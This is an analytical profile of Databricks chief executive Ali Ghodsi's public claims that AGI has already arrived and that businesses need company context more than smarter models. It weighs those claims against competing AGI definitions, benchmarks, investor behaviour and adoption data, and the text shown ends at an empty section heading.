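# Ali Ghodsi on AGI, superintelligence and the risk from AI

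## Who Ali Ghodsi is and where he has spoken about AI

Ali Ghodsi (born 1978 in Iran) is an Iranian-Swedish-American computer scientist and the chief executive of Databricks, a San Francisco company whose software stores and analyses other companies' data and, increasingly, runs AI on it. Since 2025 he has argued in interviews and on stage that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has already arrived, and that businesses need AI that knows their affairs more than they need smarter AI. In September 2026 he said he puts the danger of AI to humanity's survival close to zero. He thinks today's models are already generally capable but has doubts about the race to build something far beyond them, so the label "AGI sceptic", which he is sometimes given, fits him badly.

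### From Stockholm to Berkeley

Ghodsi trained in distributed computing, the study of how to make many computers work together on one job. His 2006 doctorate from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm was on distributed hash tables, which let a large network of computers find a piece of data without a central directory. He co-founded a small peer-to-peer company in Stockholm, taught at KTH for a year, and went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a visiting scholar in 2009.

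At Berkeley he worked with Ion Stoica, Matei Zaharia and others on sharing large clusters of computers among many users. Work from those years included a rule for dividing processors and memory fairly when some users mostly need processors and others mostly need memory. It also included Apache Spark, a free, open-source program that splits a big calculation over many machines. According to his Databricks biography, he was one of Spark's creators and is still an adjunct professor at Berkeley.

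The group worked in the AMP Lab, which Ghodsi now describes as an AI lab. In a remark quoted on the *Ali Ghodsi* page of CEOInterviews, a transcript site, he recalls that the A stood for "algorithms and AI" and that in 2009 this was the largest AI lab around. AMP actually stood for Algorithms, Machines and People. The lab officially launched in 2011 and became known for its software for very large data sets. His description is more an exaggeration than an error, because machine learning was a real part of the lab's work and Michael I. Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, was a co-director. This history is relevant here because Ghodsi takes his definition of AGI from those years. His own research was on the computing systems that AI runs on, and he did not make his name by training models or studying their safety.

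In 2013 seven people from this circle founded Databricks to build a business on Spark. Ghodsi talked about the founding in a May 2024 talk at Stanford, Stanford eCorner's *Lessons from a Large Founding Team [Entire Talk]* (2024). Stoica was the first chief executive. Ghodsi ran engineering and product management until January 2016, when he became chief executive.

### What Databricks sells

A large company keeps its sales figures in one system, its customer complaints in another and its machine logs in a third, usually in formats that don't match. Databricks sells a common store for all of this data, which sits in the customer's own cloud account and holds both structured tables and raw files. Databricks also sells governance tools, which control which employees or programs can see which data, and tools for querying and charting it.

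The newer products are for AI. Agent Bricks is a kit for building AI agents that work with a company's private data, and Lakebase is a database designed for agents to use. Genie is an assistant that answers questions about the business, such as which large customers left in the past ten days. Unity AI Gateway manages the use and cost of several AI models at once, according to the company's description in Tarre's *Databricks raises funding round at USD $188 billion* (2026). Ghodsi likens the spread of agents to a moment when "every company on the planet hired a bunch of new employees". TIME's *Ali Ghodsi* (2026) extends the comparison by describing Databricks as the secure office where many of those employees work, and says the company earns money each time they fetch data. The business already depends heavily on agents. Nolan's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi says his company will be worth $1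 trillion* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Ghodsi said AI agents had set up over 80% of new databases on the platform.

Databricks said in a September 2025 press release that it had more than 20,000 customer organisations, including Shell, Comcast, Rivian and over 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Two years earlier, its customer count was a little above 10,000.

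Investors valued Databricks at $43 billion in 2023 and $62 billion in December 2024. In August 2026 the company closed a $5 billion funding round at a valuation of $190 billion and announced a revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) above $7 billion, growing by more than 80% a year (Databricks, 2026). By November it was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $225 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August* (Dina, 2026), though the terms could still change. The company remains private, and Ghodsi says it will list its shares once AI markets are calmer.

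The most relevant investor here is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm that led Databricks' first funding round in 2013. It also co-led the $10 billion round in 2024, as Garfinkle (2024) noted in *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi on raising $10 billion, fighting for AI talent*, and the September 2025 round that Bloomberg's *Databricks Raises $1 Billion at a $100 Billion Valuation* (2025) covers. Ghodsi made several of the remarks at issue, including those on existential risk, on the firm's podcasts, where his hosts are part-owners of his company.

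### Its place in the AI industry

Databricks has tried to make its own models. In 2023 it bought MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train their own models, for $1.3 billion (Beltran, 2023, *Databricks CEO thinks we're on the verge of an 'intelligence revolution'*). In March 2024 it released its own model, DBRX, which cost about $10 million to make and, according to the company, was competitive with the open models of the day. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were soon spending far more than that. In 2025 Databricks signed deals worth $100 million each with Anthropic and OpenAI to put their models on its platform, and it offers Google's as well. Today it mostly sells access to other companies' models, together with the data those models need.

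So the frontier labs supply Databricks but also compete with it, first for staff (Ghodsi told Garfinkle of a "war for AI talent" with OpenAI and Anthropic) and more recently for customers. On 11 November 2026 Databricks launched a version of Genie that follows an office worker through the day and offers suggestions. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *Databricks' new Genie tool is the latest sign* that Anthropic had released its own office tools the day before.

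A company in this position does well if models are good, cheap and interchangeable, and if customers' own data is rarely in usable order. Ghodsi describes AI in much the same way in public. He has a large stake in being right, though that doesn't prove him wrong, and he may have built the company this way because he believed it.

### The terms he uses

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can put to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples, as was DBRX. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of making one. For a language model, engineers feed in an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the model until it predicts the next word well. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how models improve as computing power, data and model size grow. The improvement follows a fairly smooth curve, so a lab can use small training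 runs to estimate how good a run ten times larger will be before paying for it. Much of the money now going into data centres is a bet that these curves will continue.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. In Nolan's report, Ghodsi gives the example of the Royal Bank of Canada, whose agents collect earnings calls and company information and assemble research reports on shares. He says this cut many days of work to minutes. He uses "context" to mean the knowledge particular to one company (its data, definitions, processes and conversations), which a model trained on public text does not have. For instance, a general model can give the usual definition of an active customer, but not the one a specific retailer uses to count them.

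AGI means AI that can reason and learn across a broad range of tasks about as well as a person. A system would qualify if it could do an accountant's work and then learn a paralegal's job about as fast as a new recruit. Definitions vary, though. Some require only wide-ranging ability at answering questions and solving problems, while others require a system that can do most jobs unaided. Ghodsi's argument depends on which definition a listener has in mind. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in most or all kinds of thinking, such as a system that did better research than the best scientists in every field.

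### The occasions

These are the main public appearances and interviews in which he has discussed AI.

- September 2023: Ghodsi and Horowitz (2023), in *AI Food Fights in the Enterprise*, talk on a16z's own site about why large companies find AI hard to adopt. Ben Horowitz is a co-founder of the firm.
- October 2023: around a financial technology conference in Las Vegas, he tells Beltran that an "intelligence revolution" has begun, and that AI carries risks which call for the right kind of regulation.
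- Undated, from a time when Databricks was worth $61 billion: in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Databricks CEO Breaks Down the AI Hype-Cycle*, a podcast, he goes through the hype around AI and argues that people underrate its use for reading as against writing.
- 10 September 2025: he speaks with David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, at the bank's technology conference, about the founding of Databricks and the future of AI.
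- December 2025: at a Fortune conference in San Francisco he calls AI with general knowledge "a commodity". The same month, by the account in TBPN Digest (2025), he says that American start-ups are quietly building products out of Chinese open models.
- 20 May 2026: he tells the television host Jim Cramer, in *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi* (2026), that AI has a context problem and not an intelligence problem.
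- 4 June 2026: Bloomberg Technology's *Databricks CEO* (2026) is a six-minute interview at a Bloomberg event, and the source of his line "We don't need AI to get smarter".
- 16 June 2026: a second Bloomberg interview, *Context Needed to Reach AGI, Says Databricks CEO* (2026), coincides with the launch of new Genie products.
- June 2026: he opens his company's annual conference with the claim that AGI is here by the standard of 2009. The recording is *Ali Ghodsi, Co-founder and CEO, Databricks kicks off Data + AI Summit* (2026).
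- August 2026: TIME puts him on its list of the most influential people in AI, and he talks mainly about agents and security.
- September 2026: in a conversation with a16z he turns to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and to cyberattacks.
- November 2026: he speaks to Oreskovic about agents that run all day, and to the All-In podcast about growth and going public.

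### A spoken record

Ghodsi has not written an essay or paper that sets out a full position on AGI or its dangers. He has only spoken about them, often briefly and mostly on days when he had a product or a funding round to discuss. In the 4 June interview, the prepared questions were about capital, customers and stock-market listings, and he brought up AGI himself when the interviewer asked what was occupying him as chief executive. When the interviewer interrupted to ask for his evidence, he gave an anecdote about audiences raising their hands. An answer that short leaves out the definitions and exceptions that a written argument would need.

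Most people see Ghodsi's remarks in headlines and clips, some of which are misleading. The clearest example is Bloomberg's title for the 16 June interview, which implies that AGI lies ahead by claiming that AI needs context to reach it. Ghodsi's position, as the host describes it at the start of the interview, is that AGI is already here but lacks context. *CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies with billions* (Lichtenberg, 2025) has an accurate headline, but it could still mislead readers about his view of AI. The article reports that Ghodsi called start-ups with billions in funding and no revenue "clearly a bubble", and a reader could easily mistake this judgement about share prices for doubt about the technology.

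The transcripts also need to be read with care. CEOInterviews says that both AI and people check its transcripts, but in the one for the 16 June interview, a long passage under the host's name reads like Ghodsi's answer, and a question about what an ontology is appears in the middle of Ghodsi's reply. The same transcript has him saying that the fashion house Prada stores "all their cookies" in a Databricks database, where he almost certainly said "KPIs" (key performance indicators). The site's transcript of the June keynote puts about eighteen minutes of speech into one paragraph. It also gives figures of over 100,000 sign-ups and 3,139 attendees, and the second is odd for what he calls the largest conference of its kind in the world.

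Editing can also change how an argument sounds. *Ali Ghodsi on AGI*, a page that circulates as a single quotation, joins separate answers from 4 June with an ellipsis. It omits the request for evidence and the anecdote he offered in reply, so he appears to assert that AGI has arrived without giving a reason. His statements that AGI is here and that context is missing are safe to rely on, because he repeats them in nearly the same words to different audiences. A figure or phrase that appears in only one transcript is weaker evidence of what he said.

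## His claim that AGI has arrived and that the labs moved the target

Ghodsi told a Goldman Sachs technology conference on 10 September 2025 that AGI was already here. He said that chatbots meet an older definition of the term, but "we kept moving the goalposts", and the industry now wants "something even bigger", which it calls superintelligence. Business Insider reported the remark that November in *Databricks CEO says AGI is already here* (2025).

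He now objects to people using "AGI" for something in the future, but if The Logan Bartlett Show's written summary of its interview with him is accurate, he had done the same not long before. The interview took place before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the summary, he expected progress toward AGI to slow down because the computing power available for AI had grown 100-million-fold in a decade and could hardly keep growing that fast. The summary also uses the phrase "super AGI" for something that would require AI to improve itself in a loop, so he may have meant what he now calls superintelligence.

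### The definition from Berkeley

In his keynote at the Databricks conference on 16 June 2026, Ghodsi tied the claim to his first years in America. In the recording that Databricks (2026) released, he said AGI is here "by leaps and bounds" by the definition he and his colleagues used at Berkeley's AMP Lab in 2009. The recording also confirms that Bloomberg's title from the same day misstates his view. SiliconANGLE's *The AGI moment?* (2026) quotes him telling the audience, "We believe that AGI is already here".

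The best account of the 2009 definition is in an interview with him that TIME's newsletter *In the Loop* ran in early December 2025. He and his colleagues had imagined a machine that could talk, reason and spot patterns in huge quantities of data. That wording is the newsletter's paraphrase, and he doesn't seem to have given a more exact version himself. He said "never meet your heroes" of the machine, which he finds a little disappointing now that it exists.

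Ghodsi's standard is a recollection. On BG2's *AI Enterprise*, a December 2025 podcast episode, he said he had checked with some of the people from the lab, and everyone he talked to agreed that today's models would have counted as AGI. He also said that the field had kept one definition of AGI for "30, 40 years" before changing it. That can't be right, because the term is too recent. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess.

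The ambition to build a machine with human-level intelligence is much older, but researchers never agreed on a test for it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. In 2005 the Stanford AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether a machine could do the jobs people are paid to do. A researcher in 2009 could reasonably have accepted either test, and today's models do far better on Turing's than on Nilsson's.

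Ghodsi also cited newer evidence at the keynote, noting that the best models now score about 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that specialists wrote to be as hard as possible. His example from the exam was to compute the reduced 12-dimensional spin bordism of the classifying space of the Lie group G2, which is beyond nearly everyone, including most mathematicians. But six months earlier, on the BG2 podcast, he had said that people in the "quest for superintelligence" judge their own progress this way, by giving a model the hardest questions they have. A high score on such an exam shows that a model knows more than almost any person, but it is weaker evidence that the model can do the ordinary range of things a person does.

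His other evidence is the show of hands he described in *Databricks CEO*, the Bloomberg interview of 4 June. He says he has asked twenty or thirty audiences whether AGI exists, and about 10% of people raise their hands. When he then asks whether the models they use are smarter than most of their colleagues most of the time, about 90% raise their hands. (At his own conference, only about 5% thought AGI was here.) Ghodsi takes this to mean that people won't draw the obvious conclusion from their own experience. But they may mean something else by AGI, since a person can think a chatbot is smarter than a colleague and still not trust it to do that colleague's job.

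### Which definitions today's models meet

The argument has four steps:

1. In 2009, the researchers around Ghodsi used "AGI" for a machine that could talk, reason and find patterns in large amounts of data.
2. Today's models do all of this.
3. So by the standard of 2009, AGI exists.
4. People who deny it have adopted a harder standard since then, and the labs have replaced AGI with superintelligence as their goal.

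The second step is hard to dispute, and the third follows if the first is true. The strength of the argument depends on whether the lab's idea of AGI is the one worth using. Kahn (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that there is no agreed definition. The proposed definitions lead to different conclusions about whether AGI has arrived.

**Broad, human-like reasoning and learning.** Models already reason across a very wide range of subjects. They are weaker at learning, which the 2009 definition leaves out. Ghodsi acknowledged this weakness on BG2, where he said the biggest problem with current AI is that engineers "bake a model", freeze it and launch it, after which it stops learning. He said an AI doing office work would need to keep learning on the job.

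That gap has since narrowed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its launch page quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, as finding that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The overall result depends heavily on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the foundation's standard one, and the foundation said it was not claiming AGI. By this definition, Ghodsi's claim looks much stronger now than when he first made it.

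A stricter version requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a ten-point list that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up to make this testable. It includes laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adult can write such a screenplay, so that item supports Ghodsi's claim that the target has moved. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg about a simpler task. He asked GPT-5.6, an older OpenAI model, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

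OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by Information Age. This is close to Nilsson's employment test, and nobody has shown that a model meets this definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch results left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks for economic work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition hides a value judgement about which work is economically valuable.

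Ghodsi's own account of the workplace counts against his claim that AGI has arrived. He says AGI has not "permeated" organisations and that people don't yet have hundreds of agents working for them. He blames missing company knowledge rather than weak models. He may be right, but the charter's test is whether systems autonomously outperform people at most work, so failures caused by missing knowledge still count.

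Halperin suggests looking for this kind of AGI in the bond market. If investors expected much faster growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Investors can be wrong about a technology, but they have not been behaving as if AI were about to take over most human work.

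**The $100 billion test.** In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, and no model has come near that figure. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term than as a measure of intelligence, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived, and even a brilliant model would never meet the threshold if it were sold at cost.

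So Ghodsi is right by the loosest definition of AGI and has a good case by a moderately demanding one, but he has no case yet by the two definitions that concern work and money.

### Whether the labs moved the target

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine would design better ones, which would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the subject worth discussing because of both its danger and its promise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in the late 1990s and published a book with that title in 2014. OpenAI's leaders wrote about how to govern superintelligence in May 2023,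 and two months later the company set up a team to work on controlling it. None of these people took up the idea to give the field a new goal after models had reached AGI.

The labs' branding did change, and quite suddenly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, named his new company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning its attention to superintelligence. Meta gathered its AI teams under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that by August Altman was saying "AGI" was not a useful term. Ghodsi spoke at the bank's conference about two weeks later, so he was describing a recent change.

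Moving the goalposts normally means making a goal harder after somebody has reached it. Altman's post announced a further goal, and he had not said that OpenAI had reached the first. The charter's definition doesn't support Ghodsi's claim either, since it dates from four years before ChatGPT. A better example for him is another post, from February 2023, in which Altman described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a looser phrase that is easy to read as a higher standard. Even then, no model had come close to meeting the charter's 2018 definition.

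Some people have surely moved the target, though. *AGI is Here*, an internet forum post, is an honest attempt to check for this. The writer lists what they would have expected of AGI in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and the pursuit of goals, and concludes that models released in February 2026, the month of the post, qualified. These criteria are stricter than Ghodsi's, and by them AGI arrived about five months after he said it had.

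### Agreement from inside the labs

Ghodsi calls himself a contrarian on this, but others made the claim before he did. The 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued that the language models of that time had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego have since made a similar case in Nature, as Johnson reports for the university.

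People at the frontier labs, which Ghodsi says moved the target, have made similar claims. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in January 2026 that "by some definitions" AI had already surpassed human ability (Tech Newsday, *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says*, 2026). She was referring to programming, and added that Anthropic's model Claude "still can't do a lot of things that humans can do" (Briefly, *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*). In August 2026, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's Chief Futurist, argued that society may have crossed into an AGI era without fully noticing, in a conversation published through a16z (Achiam and Jaffee, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, 2026).

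The most prominent convert is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. At Ghodsi's conference in June 2026, he said that AGI was almost "a feeling, not a defined thing". When Astra came out in September, he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disagreed in Information Age. He said there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and offered to eat his hat if he was wrong.

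All this supports Ghodsi's claim that AGI has arrived but weakens his claim that the labs moved the target. If senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic say that AGI may be here, they aren't keeping it out of reach by redefining it. They are still building towards something more powerful, though, and Ghodsi can fairly ask why. In a guest lecture that Stanford (2026) recorded in the spring, he called the stress over superintelligence unwarranted and, according to a summary of the talk, blamed it for tunnel vision.

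### The bubble and the question of motive

Ghodsi's remarks on a bubble could suggest that he thinks the labs moved the target to raise money. At Fortune's conference in December 2025, he called start-ups without revenue a bubble and agreed with critics of circular financing, in which, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on its chips. Lichtenberg's report quotes him predicting that this would be "much, much, much worse" in twelve months. He seems to have been right about the scale. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and by September held $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web.

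He did not say which companies he meant. He told Garfinkle (2025), in *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi on where AI is most bubbly*, about valuations up to "thirties of billions, with almost no revenue". His examples of overcrowded businesses were simulated training grounds for AI agents and firms that send engineers to install agents for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit, since both were taking in billions of dollars a year. When the BG2 host asked whether each would be up or down a year later, he answered "up" for both. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence fits well, since it had no product and was valued at $30 billion, according to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. But that is a guess from the figures, and Ghodsi never named the company.

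He was also making this complaint before his AGI remarks. In Axios' *Databricks' Ghodsi after $10B fundraising round* (2024), he declared "peak AI bubble" on the day his company announced one of the largest funding rounds in Silicon Valley's history.

Ghodsi is not known to have said that labs talk about superintelligence to raise funds. He came closest on the BG2 podcast, when he was asked whether AI was in a bubble. He divided the field into those chasing superintelligence (he counted all the frontier labs), academic researchers who think the labs' method is wrong, and companies like his own that try to make current models useful. He said of the first group, "I would be very worried there." Earlier in the episode he had explained that they spend so freely because almost any bill for chips and power would look small if superintelligence could multiply the world's output by ten within a few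 years. That reasoning would appeal to investors, but Ghodsi presented it as what the labs believe. He called them "very smart people" and said it would be "awesome" if they succeeded. He worried that the money might be lost, but did not accuse anyone of lying to get it.

Other people make the accusation, or come close. The AI Now Institute describes claims about AGI's transformative effects as central to the industry's pitch to investors. The essayist James O'Sullivan finds it suspicious that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*. These are inferences from who benefits, and the same reasoning can be used against people who say AGI has already arrived. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, Marcus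 asked whether Huang, who had sold OpenAI the chips, had a financial incentive to say so. Ghodsi sells software for putting today's models to work, and TIME's newsletter observed in 2025 that he, too, has good reason to say those models are enough.

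## His claim that companies need context, not smarter models

Ghodsi says AGI is here, yet most offices work much as they did before. He attributes this to the models knowing too little about the companies that use them. "We don't need AI to get smarter," he told Bloomberg on 4 June 2026 in *Databricks CEO*. "It just is lacking context." He argued that if a company could capture its conversations and processes and feed them to today's models, those models could already be extremely productive. But he said nobody was really working on that, because "everybody's focused on superintelligence" and on keeping the scaling laws going.

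He had made the same case on CNBC two weeks earlier, saying in *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi* that chief executives marvel at AI but secretly have almost none of it in their own organisations. He claimed that models given a well-put question and all the context "will nail the answer every time". The day after the Bloomberg interview, in *Databricks CEO on Unifying Data & AI Agents* (2026), he called AIs without context "useless". According to a summary of his spring lecture at Stanford, he compared a model with the colleague everyone goes to because she "knows everything", much of which is in her head and not in any file.

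In 2025 he had already argued that the next giant pre-trained model would yield less value, and that the remaining work was the boring job of making AI useful. He told TIME's newsletter that Databricks could offer good quality on a specific task "because we're cheating and we're doing boring AI". He meant small agents built for one job, which cost less to run than a frontier model and make fewer mistakes at that job. His claim is more about usefulness than ability, since a new model could be far better at mathematics without being more useful to an insurer that wants its claims forms sorted.

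Ghodsi calls language models generally intelligent, although he is commonly summarized as thinking they are narrow tools. He blames their slow spread on the companies. In Lichtenberg's report from December 2025, Ghodsi says that large firms are so afraid of hackers that they "can't actually do anything". Their data is "an absolute mess" after 40 years of buying software from different vendors, lawyers slow every project down, and executives fight over who gets to be the AI person.

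That list includes much more than "context". In *Context Needed to Reach AGI, Says Databricks CEO*, he begins by saying that agents "just don't have the context", but later, according to the transcript site's summary, names security approvals as the main constraint on adoption. His best story, from the Stanford lecture, has little to do with either. Databricks builds connectors, programs that bring in data from other companies' systems. One person with a language model could write a basic connector in two days, but the company's full process took nine months, and adding AI to that process only cut it to seven and a half. Databricks then changed the process itself and shipped seven connectors in one quarter. It spent less time gathering requirements, paid outsiders to set up the systems it needed for testing, and had its teams work on several connectors at once.

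The story supports his claim that the company didn't need a better model, but the company needed to reorganise, not to get better context. The historical comparison in his lecture has the same lesson. Factories began to replace steam engines with electric motors around 1880 but saw little gain in productivity until about 1920, because at first they put one big motor where the steam engine had been and left the rest of the factory floor unchanged. *Databricks CEO Predicts 10-Year AI Services Boom For Channel* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ghodsi expects a decade of growing demand for consultants who "help us change over our companies".

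### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea is older than his claim about AGI. In September 2023, Ghodsi and Horowitz discussed whether a company with valuable data should use a large general model or train its own. Ghodsi said that if a manufacturer wanted to spot a particular defect in photographs and had good data, a small model could do this better than a very large one and cost less, though it couldn't also do unrelated tasks such as helping children with homework. He compared the race for the largest model to the excitement over Cisco in 2000, when people thought that whoever made the best routers would own the internet.

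Early in 2024 he told subscribers of The Information that language models alone left a lot to be desired and needed reliable access to real-time data, as Palazzolo reported in *Databricks CEO On What It Takes*. In a later interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, he recommended "compound AI systems", in which several components share a task, because engineers can debug and upgrade each part separately.

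In 2023, Ghodsi wanted to train models on a company's knowledge. Now he mostly wants to leave the general model unchanged and give it that knowledge when someone asks a question. He has consistently held that the value lies in the company's own data.

His forecasts about the models have been less accurate. In 2023 he expected scaling to hit diminishing returns, and he agreed when Horowitz asked whether progress would get stuck before AGI. Two years later he said AGI had arrived. In his defence, part of the progress since 2023 came from new training methods, not just larger pre-training runs. But he has already predicted the end of useful improvement too early once, which is a reason for caution about his claim that models are now smart enough.

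### Models as a commodity

Ghodsi also thinks that foundation models are becoming a commodity, meaning that buyers choose on price because competing models are about equally good. Causes include competition between the labs and the supply of open models from China, particularly Alibaba's Qwen, which he credits in TBPN Digest with speeding the process up. By June 2026 he was saying that a frontier model keeps its lead for about a month. In a remark quoted on his CEOInterviews page, he imagines asking a customer, "would you want to pay $30 million or $1 million?" The customer chooses the cheaper option, a Chinese model. He told the Stanford students that selling models would become like Amazon's book business, with thin margins and an advantage for the biggest seller. He expects the profits to go to applications, such as agents that help to discover drugs or research shares.

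Investors don't seem to agree with Ghodsi. Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Oreskovic reported that the company could be worth $1.4 trillion, about seven times Databricks' August valuation. Investors may be wrong, but Databricks' own experience is harder to dismiss. According to SiliconANGLE, Ghodsi said in June that Databricks' profit margins were shrinking because customers were running so many agents, and that customers asked about cost more than anything else. If AI were already a cheap commodity, its cost would be a smaller worry.

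Even if he is right about margins, companies may still need better models. Memory chips are a commodity, but computer makers still want better ones. Commoditisation affects who makes money from an improvement, but customers can benefit either way.

### A worked example

The central claim, that intelligence can't make up for missing knowledge, is easiest to judge with a small example. The numbers are made up.

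A software company has 1,000 customer accounts. In the past month, 900 of them logged in and 700 paid an invoice. A manager asks an agent what share of customers is inactive. The answer is 10% if "active" means a recent login and 30% if it means a paid invoice. The agent can do either calculation perfectly. But if the finance team counts by invoices, an agent that answers 10% undercounts the inactive accounts by 200.

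Better arithmetic and knowledge of every accounting textbook don't help here, because the finance team's choice is specific to this company. Even a fairly weak model could answer correctly if it were given the team's definition in a single sentence. This is the strength of Ghodsi's argument, and it applies to many ordinary questions at work.

Databricks' answer to the problem is Genie Ontology, a map of what a company knows and how the pieces connect: who has read each document, what it is about and what its terms mean. Ghodsi says that today's agents look for this information one document at a time, as if Google visited websites one by one for every query. The ontology is meant to work like Google's index, which is built in advance. In the example, it would link the word "active" to the definition in the finance team's reports. Genie One, the assistant that uses the ontology, would then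 calculate the 30% from the invoices. Ghodsi says that Genie "computes" while other agents "recite", meaning they search for a document that already contains the answer. He says the drug maker Novo Nordisk uses Genie to follow results from its obesity studies that nobody has written up yet.

A good reply to this argument is that a capable agent can find the definition itself. It can search the company's files, ask the manager which meaning she has in mind, or work it out from past figures. Suppose last quarter's board report put inactive customers at 28%. The agent could recalculate that quarter's figure both ways, get 9% from logins and 28% from invoices, and conclude that the company counts invoices. A weaker model might not think of this check, or might make a mistake in it. So finding context is itself a capability, and smarter models should be better at it.

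Ghodsi's own spending suggests that Databricks needs AI to get smarter, at least at getting context. He said in June that a big research team was working on Genie with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other advanced techniques, and that Databricks was hiring hundreds of expensive researchers and spending a lot on AI chips. He also admitted at his conference that getting context into AI is "harder than one can imagine". According to a summary of another lecture in the same Stanford course, the bottleneck is that models don't keep learning on the job, a weakness Ghodsi himself pointed out on BG2. An agent that learned the meaning of "active" in its first week, as a new employee does, would need much less of what Databricks sells.

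The reply has limits, because a smarter model can do little more than a weaker one if the definition is only in the finance director's head and she is on holiday, or if the agent has no permission to open the finance folder. The importance of Ghodsi's claim therefore depends on how much of a company's knowledge is out of reach rather than merely hard to find.

### Evidence from companies

Adoption has been slow. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Oreskovic writes that AI has become indispensable in programming but that most other business functions are still experimenting with it. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Models got much better over the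 same period. If a lack of intelligence had been the main obstacle, more companies should have seen some effect on their profits by now.

Research on programmers points the same way. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. So a large increase in what models produce can lead to only a small increase in what reaches customers. But this is weak evidence for context in particular, because much of the context a model needs is already in the code, where it can read it. The delay may well come from reviewing, testing and deciding what to build, as it did with Databricks' connectors.

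Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who unlike Ghodsi have no data platform to sell, reach a similar conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That chasm is a shortcoming of the models, and much office work is open-ended. Reliability is a related problem. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn warned in March 2026 that it was lagging behind what agents could do, and a model can be unreliable even when it has every relevant document.

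Ghodsi's advice to use cheaper models for routine jobs also has some support. In November 2026, Fortune's Amanda Gerut reported a finding by Wharton business school and the consulting firm Accenture that most work doesn't need the top models, though companies may be paying for them anyway. The finding doesn't show how valuable the remaining work is.

### Evidence from better models

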